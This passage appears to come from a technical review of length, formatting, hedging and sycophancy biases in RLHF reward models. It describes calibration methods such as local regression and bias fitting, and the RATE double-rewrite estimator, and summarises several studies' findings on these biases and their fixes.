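Training therefore moved the score on harmlessness in the intended direction and weakened one spoiler without removing it. (Whether a reward for eloquence is a fault is debatable, since many readers would count clear, fluent writing as part of quality.)

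In 26% of the pairs, the later version still gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected, down from 43% for the earlier version. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the human choice but the later version did not.

These disagreements are not all errors by the reward model. Among pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one response, the labels matched the human choice 86% of the time when both versions had agreed with that choice, but only 34% of the time when neither had. Revel and colleagues suspect that many human choices in the dataset are noisy, because the two responses are often hard to tell apart. In 73% of the pairs, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response. These data also can't rule out the possibility that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model misjudge helpfulness in the same way.

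The coefficients are limited evidence of how the reward model works. The regression controls only for the features that GPT-4 Turbo labelled, so an unlabelled feature that raises reward and often accompanies eloquence would inflate the coefficient for eloquence. Some of the labels also changed when a different language model assigned them. And because each label is either yes or no, the regression can't show the shape of the relationship between a feature and reward.

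### Estimating the length curve

Length has no such restriction, since it takes many values. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the whole curve of reward against length and then remove it. They assume that a response's reward is the sum of a calibrated reward, which reflects quality, and a bias that depends only on its length in characters. Their main method is locally weighted regression, which fits many short lines instead of one long one:

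1. Take one response and find the others closest to it in length, for example the nearest third of the collection.
2. Give each of these the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length from the first response and D is the largest distance in the group. A response of identical length gets a weight of 1, and one at the edge of the group gets 0.
3. Fit a straight line of reward against length with these weights, and read off its height at the first response's length. This is the expected reward at that length.
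4. Do the same for every response. Then reduce the weight of responses whose rewards lie far from the curve, and fit it again a few times so that outliers don't distort it.
5. Subtract the expected reward from each response's actual reward, and rank the responses by what remains.

Suppose the expected reward is 1.0 at 100 words and 2.2 at 400 words. Subtracting the expected reward leaves 0.8 for a 100-word response that scored 1.8, and 0.3 for a 400-word response that scored 2.5. The longer response scored 0.7 higher before the correction and scores 0.5 lower after it. The procedure needs no new training. Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

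Reward rose with length in nine of ten reward models tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The rank correlations for these nine were between 0.18 and 0.41, and their curves of reward against length were not straight lines. The tenth model, which its developers had trained to resist such biases, had a correlation of −0.04.

The results for that tenth model show why it helps to estimate the curve before subtracting anything. A common but cruder correction deducts a fixed amount per character. Huang and colleagues used 0.001, which clearly overcorrected the tenth model, pushing its correlation to −0.30, whereas local regression left it at −0.04. The same deduction had no visible effect on a model called Eurus, whose rewards run into the hundreds. Estimating the curve avoids having to choose a penalty to suit each reward model's scale.

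### What removing the curve gained

Across 33 reward models, local regression raised the RewardBench score by 2.93 points on average, or by 3.11 when Huang and colleagues applied the fixed penalty first. Five models got worse under local regression alone, by about one point at most. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

However, RewardBench favours short responses. Always picking the shorter response is correct for 60% of its pairs, and for 90% in its hardest chat category. When Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated curve, which leaves a preference for short responses, the average gain rose to 3.14 points. A higher RewardBench score can therefore mean either that a reward model has lost its length bias or that it has acquired a bias towards short responses.

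Their training experiments offer better evidence. They scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and trained language models on these pairs with DPO. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, calibrated rewards raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.8% to 51.4%, and the average response shrank from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. The fixed penalty did nearly as well, at 50.0%. These experiments all involved choosing among existing responses, which is an easier test than best-of-N with a large N.

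The method also depends on the strong assumption that long responses are on average no better than short ones. If they are better, subtracting the curve removes some of the reward for quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when, for example, every prompt asks for a particular length. They let the user scale the subtraction, but the right scale depends on how much of the curve is bias, which can't be determined from the curve alone.

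Pooling over prompts causes a related problem. A straight line fitted to the eight responses about Peru and marathons rises by 0.6 for every 100 words. If two responses to the same prompt earned equal rewards but one is 100 words longer, subtracting this line makes the longer one's reward 0.6 lower, and the predicted preference for the shorter one becomes 65%. The reward model had no length bias for either prompt, so the correction has created one. Local regression could avoid this here because the two prompts' response lengths don't overlap, but in a collection of thousands of prompts they do.

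### A learned curve and its bend

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a neural network to learn the curve relating length to reward, and retrains the reward model instead of adjusting its scores afterwards. The first stage trains an ordinary reward model, which acquires any length bias in the data. In the second stage, a tiny network with about 6,400 parameters receives only a response's length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It is trained so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Because correlation ignores scale, the network learns the shape of the curve but not its size, so one could not simply subtract its output from the reward.

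The third stage therefore retrains the reward model to minimize the sum of the usual Bradley-Terry loss and the size of the correlation between the reward and the learned curve. The first term trains the model to predict people's choices, and the second makes its scores less correlated with the curve. Training switches between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve can follow any length bias that remains.

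On Anthropic's data, the learned curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. A single correlation or a per-word penalty would not capture this bend, because both give an extra 50 words the same weight at any length.

The retrained model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, had more even accuracy across pairs in which people had chosen the longer response and pairs in which they had chosen the shorter one. Its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on the former and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on the latter. Overall accuracy changed little, from 70.1% to 69.8%. When the model was used to pick the best of eight responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, while the average length of the picks fell from 638 to 543 characters.

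The bend's contribution to these gains is less clear. A version that fitted a straight line instead of a flexible curve reached 71.7%, less than a point below the full method. A version with a polynomial curve reached only 67.1%, below the uncorrected model. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the length trend, even with a straight line, and a poorly fitted curve can make results worse.

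The bend also has two plausible explanations. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes it as consistent with diminishing returns from useful detail, in which case a good reward model should produce a curve that levels off. But a reward model that had learned a crude rule such as "very short answers are bad" would produce much the same curve. One has to know what the extra tokens contained to tell the two explanations apart.

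### Length as a carrier of information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes the strongest case that length matters mainly because of what it carries. The paper assumes that a judge's view of a response's quality increases with the sum of its desirability, which does not depend on length, and its information mass, which does:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

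The paper measures information mass with conditional entropy, roughly how much remains unpredictable about a response once the instruction is known.

The paper had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions within five length ranges. A GPT-4 judge then compared these answers with ones GPT-4 wrote without length restrictions, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length in words | Win rate | Entropy |
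|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 364 |
| 355 | 47.3% | 414 |
| 541 | 62.6% | 435 |
| 708 | 71.2% | 447 |
| 913 | 67.0% | 456 |

The win rate rises more and more slowly and then falls, while entropy keeps rising. The paper attributes the fall to lower desirability, because very long answers become less consistent. This is plausible, but the paper didn't measure desirability separately in this comparison, and one could use an unmeasured quantity to explain almost any departure from the entropy curve. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, since irrelevant digressions can be hard to predict too.

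The human results support the general idea. Against the same unrestricted answers, people preferred GPT-4's concise answers only 10.8% of the time and its detailed ones 61.6% of the time. When the paper replaced the unrestricted answers with ones from the same length band, the concise answers' win rate rose to 29.6%, which removed much of their disadvantage. The length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues was 35.2% for the concise answers, far above the 10.8% that people gave them. The paper counts this gap as a failure of the correction, which seems too harsh because a preference at equal length is a different quantity from a preference when lengths differ.

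The evidence is thinner for reward models. In the paper, ten reward models scored concise, ordinary and detailed GPT-4 answers, with average rewards of 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09. All ten ranked the three kinds of answer in that order, from lowest to highest. The paper presents this as length bias, but its theory predicts the same order for a reward model that responds only to information.

If the theory is right, it is misleading to call length spurious unless the amount of information is held fixed. The attribute to remove would be padding, which can't be identified from length alone. But the theory describes what judges want, and a reward model trained on their choices could still have learned to reward length itself.

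### When quality and length rise together

If longer responses to a prompt were more helpful, reward would correlate positively with length within that prompt, even for a reward model that measured helpfulness perfectly and ignored length. Comparing responses to the same prompt therefore avoids the problem of pooling across prompts, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

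Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response was the preferred one in only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in their three datasets. They then tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses during training. Most gaps stayed near zero, and the few confident predictions mostly favoured the longer response. When the model was confidently wrong, the rejected response was overwhelmingly the longer one. Quality, as measured by the labels, can't explain those rewards. But a model that rewarded informative responses would make the same mistakes wherever the labels favoured brevity, so the result makes a length shortcut more likely without proving it.

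The raw correlation between reward and length can have the opposite sign from the effect of length on reward. Fein and colleagues report a correlation of 0.369 on the newer RewardBench 2 for one reward model in which they had also detected overcorrection for length. If the longer responses in a collection are better in other ways, a model can give them higher rewards overall while still penalizing length.

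Correcting for more attributes doesn't always improve results. Huang and colleagues also applied their method to formatting, measured by counting headers, lists and bold text, and gained 1.86 points on RewardBench. Correcting for formatting and length together gained 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 from length alone. They suggest that the two attributes overlap, since longer answers tend to have more formatting, and that their method doesn't account for this. Accuracy and useful detail are harder to measure than formatting, so causal estimates of the length effect rely on rewritten responses.

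## Changing one attribute at a time by rewriting

Estimating the effect of length alone requires a counterfactual pair of responses that differ only in length. Preference datasets rarely contain such pairs, so researchers have a language model write the missing version. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to make existing responses longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else", then scored the versions with a reward model. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers told it not to. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

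The aim is to estimate an average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of cause and effect. Write y₁ for a response that has the attribute, y₀ for the same response without it, and r for the reward. Then

average treatment effect = average of r(y₁) − r(y₀).

The data contain each response either with the attribute or without it, and the rewrite serves as the missing version. Researchers can also average the change in reward over only the responses that originally had the attribute, or only those that lacked it. The two results may differ, because cutting detail from a long answer might lower the reward more than adding detail to a short one would raise it.

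The method that Reber and colleagues call naive subtracts the average reward of the short responses in a dataset from the average reward of the long ones. It needs no rewriting, but it has the same weaknesses as a raw correlation.

### Why a single rewrite misleads

When GPT-4o rewrites a text to change one attribute, it also corrects spelling and tidies formatting without being asked, so comparing the original with its rewrite does not isolate that attribute.

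To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues picked an attribute that should not affect reward, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. With typos in 30% of the words, two of the reviews scored as follows.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | −7.6 (vowel) | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
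| Without typos | −5.2 (consonant) | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

GPT-4o changed the opening of the first review from "It wsa great to see" to "Great to see" and also fixed the typos. The original's reward minus the rewrite's is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. From this comparison, starting with a vowel appears to lower the reward by two points, enough for the Bradley-Terry formula to predict an 88% preference for the rewrite. The second rewrite restored the vowel ("It was great to see") but not the typos. The difference between the two rewrites is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct because starting with a vowel has no effect here.

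The second review contains a stranger error that also carries over from the first rewrite to the second. "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" in the first and "My ex-girlfriend" in the second, so both rewrites get the relationship wrong in the same way.

Averaged over the two reviews, the estimated effect of the vowel is −1.0 with the single rewrite and −0.05 with the double rewrite. The single-rewrite estimate is wrong because only one group of originals had much to tidy. Suppose tidying adds an average of c₁ to the reward of originals with the attribute and c₀ to the reward of those without it. If the two groups are the same size, the single-rewrite estimate is off by (c₀ − c₁)/2. This error would be zero if tidying added the same amount to both groups, but here c₁ is 2.0 and c₀ is 0.1, so the error is −0.95. In real data, short answers may well be sloppier than long ones.

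### Comparing two rewrites

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that gives response y the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that takes it away. If the original had the attribute, the method calculates

d = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)),

and if the original lacked it,

d = r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

In both cases, d is the reward of the version with the attribute minus the reward of the version without it, and the original's reward is not used. The average of d over all responses estimates the average treatment effect.

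Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. They divide the properties of a response into the chosen attribute w, other properties z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and properties e that it may change (such as the grammar). The first assumption is that each rewrite draws a new e from the same distribution, whether it adds the attribute or removes it. The second is that e contributes to the reward separately from everything else:

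r(y) = a(w, z) + b(e).

For a response that had the attribute, let e₁ be the changeable properties after the first rewrite and e₂ those after the second. Then

d = a(1, z) + b(e₂) − a(0, z) − b(e₁).

Since e₁ and e₂ come from the same distribution, b(e₁) and b(e₂) have the same average and cancel. This leaves a(1, z) − a(0, z), the true effect for that response. The same argument covers responses that lacked the attribute. The proof also shows that the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many responses.

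Rewriting errors can cancel even when the rewriter doesn't tidy everything. In one review full of typos, GPT-4o corrected the first sentence and left nearly all the rest unchanged. The reward rose from 0.052 to 0.062 after the first rewrite and stayed at 0.062 after the second, so the single-rewrite estimate still showed an effect, while the double-rewrite estimate showed almost none.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens a text and removes them whenever it shortens one. The headings' effect on reward then doesn't cancel, and RATE counts it as an effect of length. The second assumption fails if the reward model rewards length only in well-written answers. RATE would then measure the effect of length in GPT-4o's tidy prose and miss that length had no effect on reward in the messier originals. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that imperfect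 rewrites can give the right answer under some conditions, not as evidence that those conditions usually hold.

### Tests with a known answer

In the full version of the vowel experiment, the researchers varied the share of misspelled words and scored the reviews with FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3. As the typos increased, the naive method and the single rewrite both gave larger estimates of the penalty for starting with a vowel. The double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

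In a second experiment, Reber and colleagues used a classifier that estimates how positive a text is as the reward model, because its length effect should be close to zero. They built 11 versions of a film-review dataset. In the first, half of the reviews of each sentiment were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. They report 9,374 reviews per version, but their table of counts, which leaves out reviews too long for the classifier, adds up to about 9,148. The naive estimate of the length effect grew sharply as length and sentiment became more strongly correlated. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards while the double-rewrite estimate stayed steady.

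In both experiments the true effect was approximately zero, so a method that shrank every effect towards zero would also have passed. A third experiment partly addresses this problem by measuring the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, another open reward model, with 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. As the researchers increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, the naive estimate rose and RATE's stayed nearly constant. Nobody knows the true effect here, so the result shows that RATE is stable but not that its estimate is accurate.

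### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared the methods on several highly ranked reward models. They divided each effect by the spread of the rewards to put the models on one scale. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One model, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of FsfairX, including length bias. Measured with RATE, it improved on FsfairX by less than it did when measured with the naive method, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

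The researchers conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. It seems well supported that part of the bias is an artefact, but the evidence doesn't show that most of it is. When the naive method is used on answers to many different questions, it also pools across prompts, but pooling can't explain the high correlations that Singhal and colleagues found within single prompts.

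The paper lists eight randomly chosen answers to questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with ArmoRM's scores for all three versions of each answer. The longer version scores higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its rewrite, by 0.019 on average. It scores higher in five of the eight comparisons between the two rewrites, by 0.002 on average. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much of an apparent length effect a second rewrite can remove.

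In another ELI5 example, about why shaking one's limbs after stretching feels good, the sign reverses. The original answer has about 70 words and scores 0.113, while GPT-4o's longer version has about 120 words and scores 0.127. Comparing these two suggests that a longer answer earns more reward. RATE instead compares the longer version with the second rewrite, which has about 55 words and scores 0.138, higher than both other versions. By this comparison, the longer version loses reward.

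### Content that a second rewrite can't restore

RATE's smaller effects could also come from weak rewrites. One HelpSteer prompt asks for hit songs from the early 2000s. The original answer lists five, with artists and chart positions, and ArmoRM gives it 0.102. Asked to make this answer less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s", which scores 0.059. Asked to make that version helpful again, it added a friendly opening but no songs, and the score rose only to 0.068. RATE therefore estimates the effect of helpfulness as 0.009, while comparing the first rewrite with the original gives 0.043. Removing the songs lowered the score substantially, but GPT-4o couldn't restore the same songs in the second rewrite because the first no longer listed them.

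This doesn't look like an isolated case. Of the eight randomly chosen HelpSteer examples for helpfulness that the paper prints, seven began as helpful answers. The first rewrite lowered their scores by 0.038 on average. The second left the average unchanged, and three of the seven "more helpful" versions scored lower than the less helpful ones. In one, the first rewrite reduced an answer about anxiety treatments to "There are pills and talking", and the second asked the user for more details about pills.

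The first assumption fails for helpfulness because the first rewrite destroyed content that the second could not recover, so a small RATE effect there should not be counted as a failed monotonicity test. Length can have the same problem, since shortening an answer can remove facts that lengthening it again won't restore.

A narrower instruction than "make it shorter" might help. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models as judges, tells its rewriter to remove only redundancy and filler from Yelp reviews and to "keep every fact, number, name and claim". It then checks each pair against a set of constraints before accepting it. This comes much closer to isolating padding.

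### Comparing reward models with people

Even an accurate estimate of an attribute's effect doesn't show whether the reward model is wrong, since people might like the longer version too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds human judges to RATE's double rewrite. It studies five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, defined as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

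For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to increase the attribute, and then rewrote the result to reduce it again. The two rewrites formed a pair. Four reward models scored both versions, and three people chose between them by majority vote. The pairs for the vagueness attribute were about language-technology research, and the researchers judged those themselves.

The reward models preferred the version with more of the attribute in over 60% of pairs on average. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs (the miscalibration rate). The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the reward models preferred the version with more of it in 47.5% of pairs and people did in 20.9%.

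A high preference rate isn't a fault in itself. The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did. (Three language models used as judges were worse, choosing it about 75–85% of the time against about 50% for people.)

The miscalibration rate is also hard to interpret because people often disagreed. Of the 100 pairs for length, 11 had no majority, and the agreement rate reported for the other 89 implies that all three judges agreed on only 14. A reward model that chose the longer version at random in 33.7% of pairs, the same rate as people, would disagree with the human majority on about 45% of pairs. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on matching people pair by pair.

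Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much the two versions in each pair differed in the attribute, for example in number of tokens, and correlated this difference with the choices. Averaged over the attributes, human choices went mildly against the attribute (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model's choices moderately favoured it (+0.36).

The training data offer a partial explanation. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from it, when only one of the two responses was structured, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. This second preference is slight, and the researchers suggest that reward models amplify such patterns.

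### Retraining on rewritten responses

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on new comparisons. They took existing pairs, had GPT-4o add the unwanted attribute to the rejected response, and kept the chosen response as the winner. Between 500 and 1,000 such comparisons per attribute were enough to change the scores noticeably. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

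| Attribute | Change in preference for the version with more of it | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

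Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The preference for longer versions fell, but the change in agreement for length could easily be due to chance.

As the researchers say, the small rises for structure and sycophancy are consistent with overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured those attributes more than people did. The new data encourages overcorrection because the attribute appears in the losing response of every new comparison, so a reward model can lower its loss by penalising the attribute as well as by ignoring it. It would be safer to measure the gap between the reward model's preferences and people's first, and to retrain only for attributes where there is one.

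### How far the two studies conflict

RATE reduced the apparent effect of length. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite and still found a preference for longer versions that people don't share, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Reber and colleagues report an average change in reward, while Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the longer version wins. A 60.1% win rate is compatible with a small average effect. For example, if the longer version gains 0.2 in six of ten pairs and loses 0.3 in the other four, it wins 60% of the time, but the average effect is zero. The eight ELI5 answers came close to this, with five wins and an average gain of only 0.002.

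The length changes differ too, despite nearly identical instructions. RATE used ELI5 answers and film reviews written by people, often untidily, and shortened the long ones and lengthened the short ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues always started from GPT-4o's answers and lengthened them first. Their wordier sample answer about exercise also adds content, such as jogging for 30 minutes a day and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. In the stretching example, GPT-4o mostly repeated what was already in the answer. A longer rewrite can add padding or detail, and both studies left that choice largely to GPT-4o.

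RATE also tested different reward models, including FsfairX, ArmoRM and the NCSOFT model. The four that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined share one training collection, so the 60.1% may reflect that collection more than reward models in general.

The studies suggest that naive comparisons exaggerate length bias, but that some reward models do give higher scores to longer versions that people like less. A reward model with a small average length effect may still not match human preferences. For example, if people prefer the shorter version in two-thirds of pairs, a model whose scores don't depend on length won't reflect that preference.

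### Hidden reversals and unreliable rewrites

An average effect, like a pooled correlation, can hide preferences that differ or reverse between kinds of prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, rewrote responses to add seven kinds of formatting and scored them with Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Over 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only bold text. Over 64 prompts that asked for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. That preference may be sensible, since steps suit a list, but it did not show up in the average over the varied prompts.

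RATE and the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues also compare only two levels of an attribute, and for length those levels have no fixed word counts. One pair might compare 55 words with 120, and another 200 with 230. The average effect therefore can't be read as a reward per word or as a point on a known curve of reward against length. To test the shape of that curve, every version would have to be a rewrite of a set length, so that the tidying that comes with rewriting affects each version in the same way.

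Other researchers have dealt with imperfect rewriting differently. Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies and looked for biases that all three revealed. This guards against effects specific to one rewriter, but not against changes that all three make, such as fixing typos. They mostly compared the rewrite with the original, so their results are open to the bias that RATE removes, although they told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) lengthened and shortened responses, and had their model learn separately whatever all rewrites have in common, so that it wouldn't count this as an effect of length.

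He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested proposed explanations of a reward model's choices by adding a trait to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. Even with their best-performing setup, both changes had the expected effect for only 48.4% of the explanations. Adding the trait raised the reward 65.3% of the time, and removing it lowered the reward 58.6% of the time. Tidying the text during the rewrite could produce this difference, because it raises the reward in both tests, which helps the first and hurts the second. The difference could equally arise because the two tests start from different responses.

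No method has a correct answer to check a rewrite against. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewrites as training data, calls exact counterfactuals of text intractable and uses approximations instead. Fixed test suites, such as those Fein and colleagues ran on five reward models, at least give every model the same items. Reber and colleagues judged their rewrites by reading them, and avoided attributes that don't apply to every response. When GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

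Wang and colleagues checked their rewrites more systematically, for example by having one model guess from a pair which attribute had changed. They also measured how often the rewriter had added the attribute. The success rate was between 91.8% and 99.9% for 16 of the 17 attributes. It was only 77.3% for using long bullet points instead of short ones, the attribute closest to length.

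## Directional and invariance tests on current reward models

Fein and colleagues ran their fixed test suite on five open reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which applies one training pipeline to different language models. One of these is built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (Skywork-Llama-8B), and the other two on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI. These four are recent, and Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

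### Padding a correct answer

The length test uses GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can be made much longer and stay correct. Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect one (184 words). They then told Llama 3.1 to make the correct solution at least two to three times longer without changing the answer, which raised its average length to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

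| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Padded correct beats incorrect | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the two are about equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for length rather than skill at mathematics. The four newer models are biased against length. The AllenAI model's fall of 25 points means that on at least a quarter of the problems, a correct solution that had scored higher than the incorrect one scored lower after padding. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but penalise the longer version by different amounts, so the underlying language model seems to affect the size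 of the penalty.

"Padded" is a loose description of the longer solutions, because the instruction asked for more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context, some of which a pupil might welcome. But a fairly small language model that triples the length of a solution may also muddle a step, and the solution would then deserve a lower score. Padding the incorrect solution as well would help to show whether the reward model is penalising length or damaged reasoning. If it penalises only length, padding both solutions should restore the original accuracy, whereas accuracy should stay low if the padding damages the reasoning.

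### A length penalty with a positive correlation

Skywork-Llama-8B penalises padding in this test, yet its rewards correlate positively with length (0.267) over the responses in RewardBench 2. The correlations for the other newer models range from 0.296 to 0.465. These figures alone would suggest that all the models favour long responses, but adding a length penalty to correct for this would make Skywork-Llama-8B penalise padding even more.

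Both results can hold if the longer responses are better in other ways. Suppose the reward is q − 0.5·log₂(L/100), where q is quality and L is length in words. A 100-word response with q = 1 scores 1.0, and a 200-word response with q = 2 scores 1.5. The longer response scores higher, but padding the shorter one to 200 words lowers its score to 0.5.

The RewardBench 2 figures also pool responses to different prompts. Fein and colleagues therefore drew 64 responses to each prompt from a small Llama model and calculated the correlation within each prompt. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the average was 0.134 on AlpacaEval's varied instructions and only 0.022 on GSM8K. The positive correlation nearly disappears in mathematics, where the padding test found the penalty, but persists on open-ended instructions, perhaps because longer responses there contain more of what the model rewards. The AllenAI model,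 which has the largest padding penalty, has a slightly negative correlation within AlpacaEval prompts (−0.061).

The same data show how a pooled correction can go wrong. Fein and colleagues also subtracted the length curve with the method of Huang and colleagues. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a success. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For the two Skywork-Qwen models, the correlation went from 0.065 to −0.138 and from 0.088 to −0.228, so the correction had created a bias towards short responses. On GSM8K it overshot in the other direction, and the four newer models, which had started close to zero, ended between 0.074 and 0.146. When the reward models then chose the best of 64 solutions, average accuracy was 61.2%, against 62.1% without the correction. (A repair that removes a length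 direction from the model's internal state did better on both sets of prompts.)

### Hedged answers and an order with four levels

For hedging, Fein and colleagues specify an order for four answers to the same question:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

A reward model that is competent at the task should score a confident answer above a hedged one only when the answer is correct, and should never score a wrong answer above a correct one. Hedged answers open with a short phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions come from four sets, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

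The newer models nearly always satisfy the first inequality. On questions they had answered correctly without hedging, they scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and question set. The last inequality mostly fails. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one in only 0.7% to 10% of cases. The one clear exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

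Reward models make their most damaging errors when comparing a hedged correct answer with a direct wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On the GSM8K questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer higher in only 26.5% of cases.

A test with two levels would have missed this. Under the order above, a reward model should prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, so a directional test on correct answers alone would give these models nearly perfect scores. The problem is that the penalty for hedging is too large and often outweighs correctness. The penalty also depends little on whether the reward model can answer the question. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one in 87% to 100% of cases on questions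 it got wrong, and in 93% to 100% on questions it got right.

### The user's opinion and the place of the answer

To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues added a line to each question in which the user suggests an answer. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was clearly an error. Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with wrong suggestions in 23.7% of cases, Skywork-Llama-8B in 30.8%, the AllenAI model in 58.3% and the DeBERTa model in 63.3%. Correct suggestions caused errors too. Skywork-Llama-8B agreed with them only 89.3% of the time, so in about one case in ten it no longer ranked the correct answer first.

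A test of answer position only reorders the options in the question, so rewriting can't distort the result. One version puts the options in a running list with the correct one either first or last. Moving the correct option changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24.3 points on GSM8K but made no difference on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. A reward model may therefore pass an invariance test on one kind of question and fail the same test on another.

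### Changing both responses alike

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of changes by applying 28 transformations to the prompts and response pairs of RewardBench. Each transformation should preserve either the meaning or the ranking. Some follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition errors. A third group is designed for particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in code.

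Some of these changes, such as putting an answer inside twenty quotation marks, do affect quality, so Wu and colleagues don't require the rewards to stay the same. They usually change both responses in a pair in the same way and check whether the reward model still scores the better one higher.

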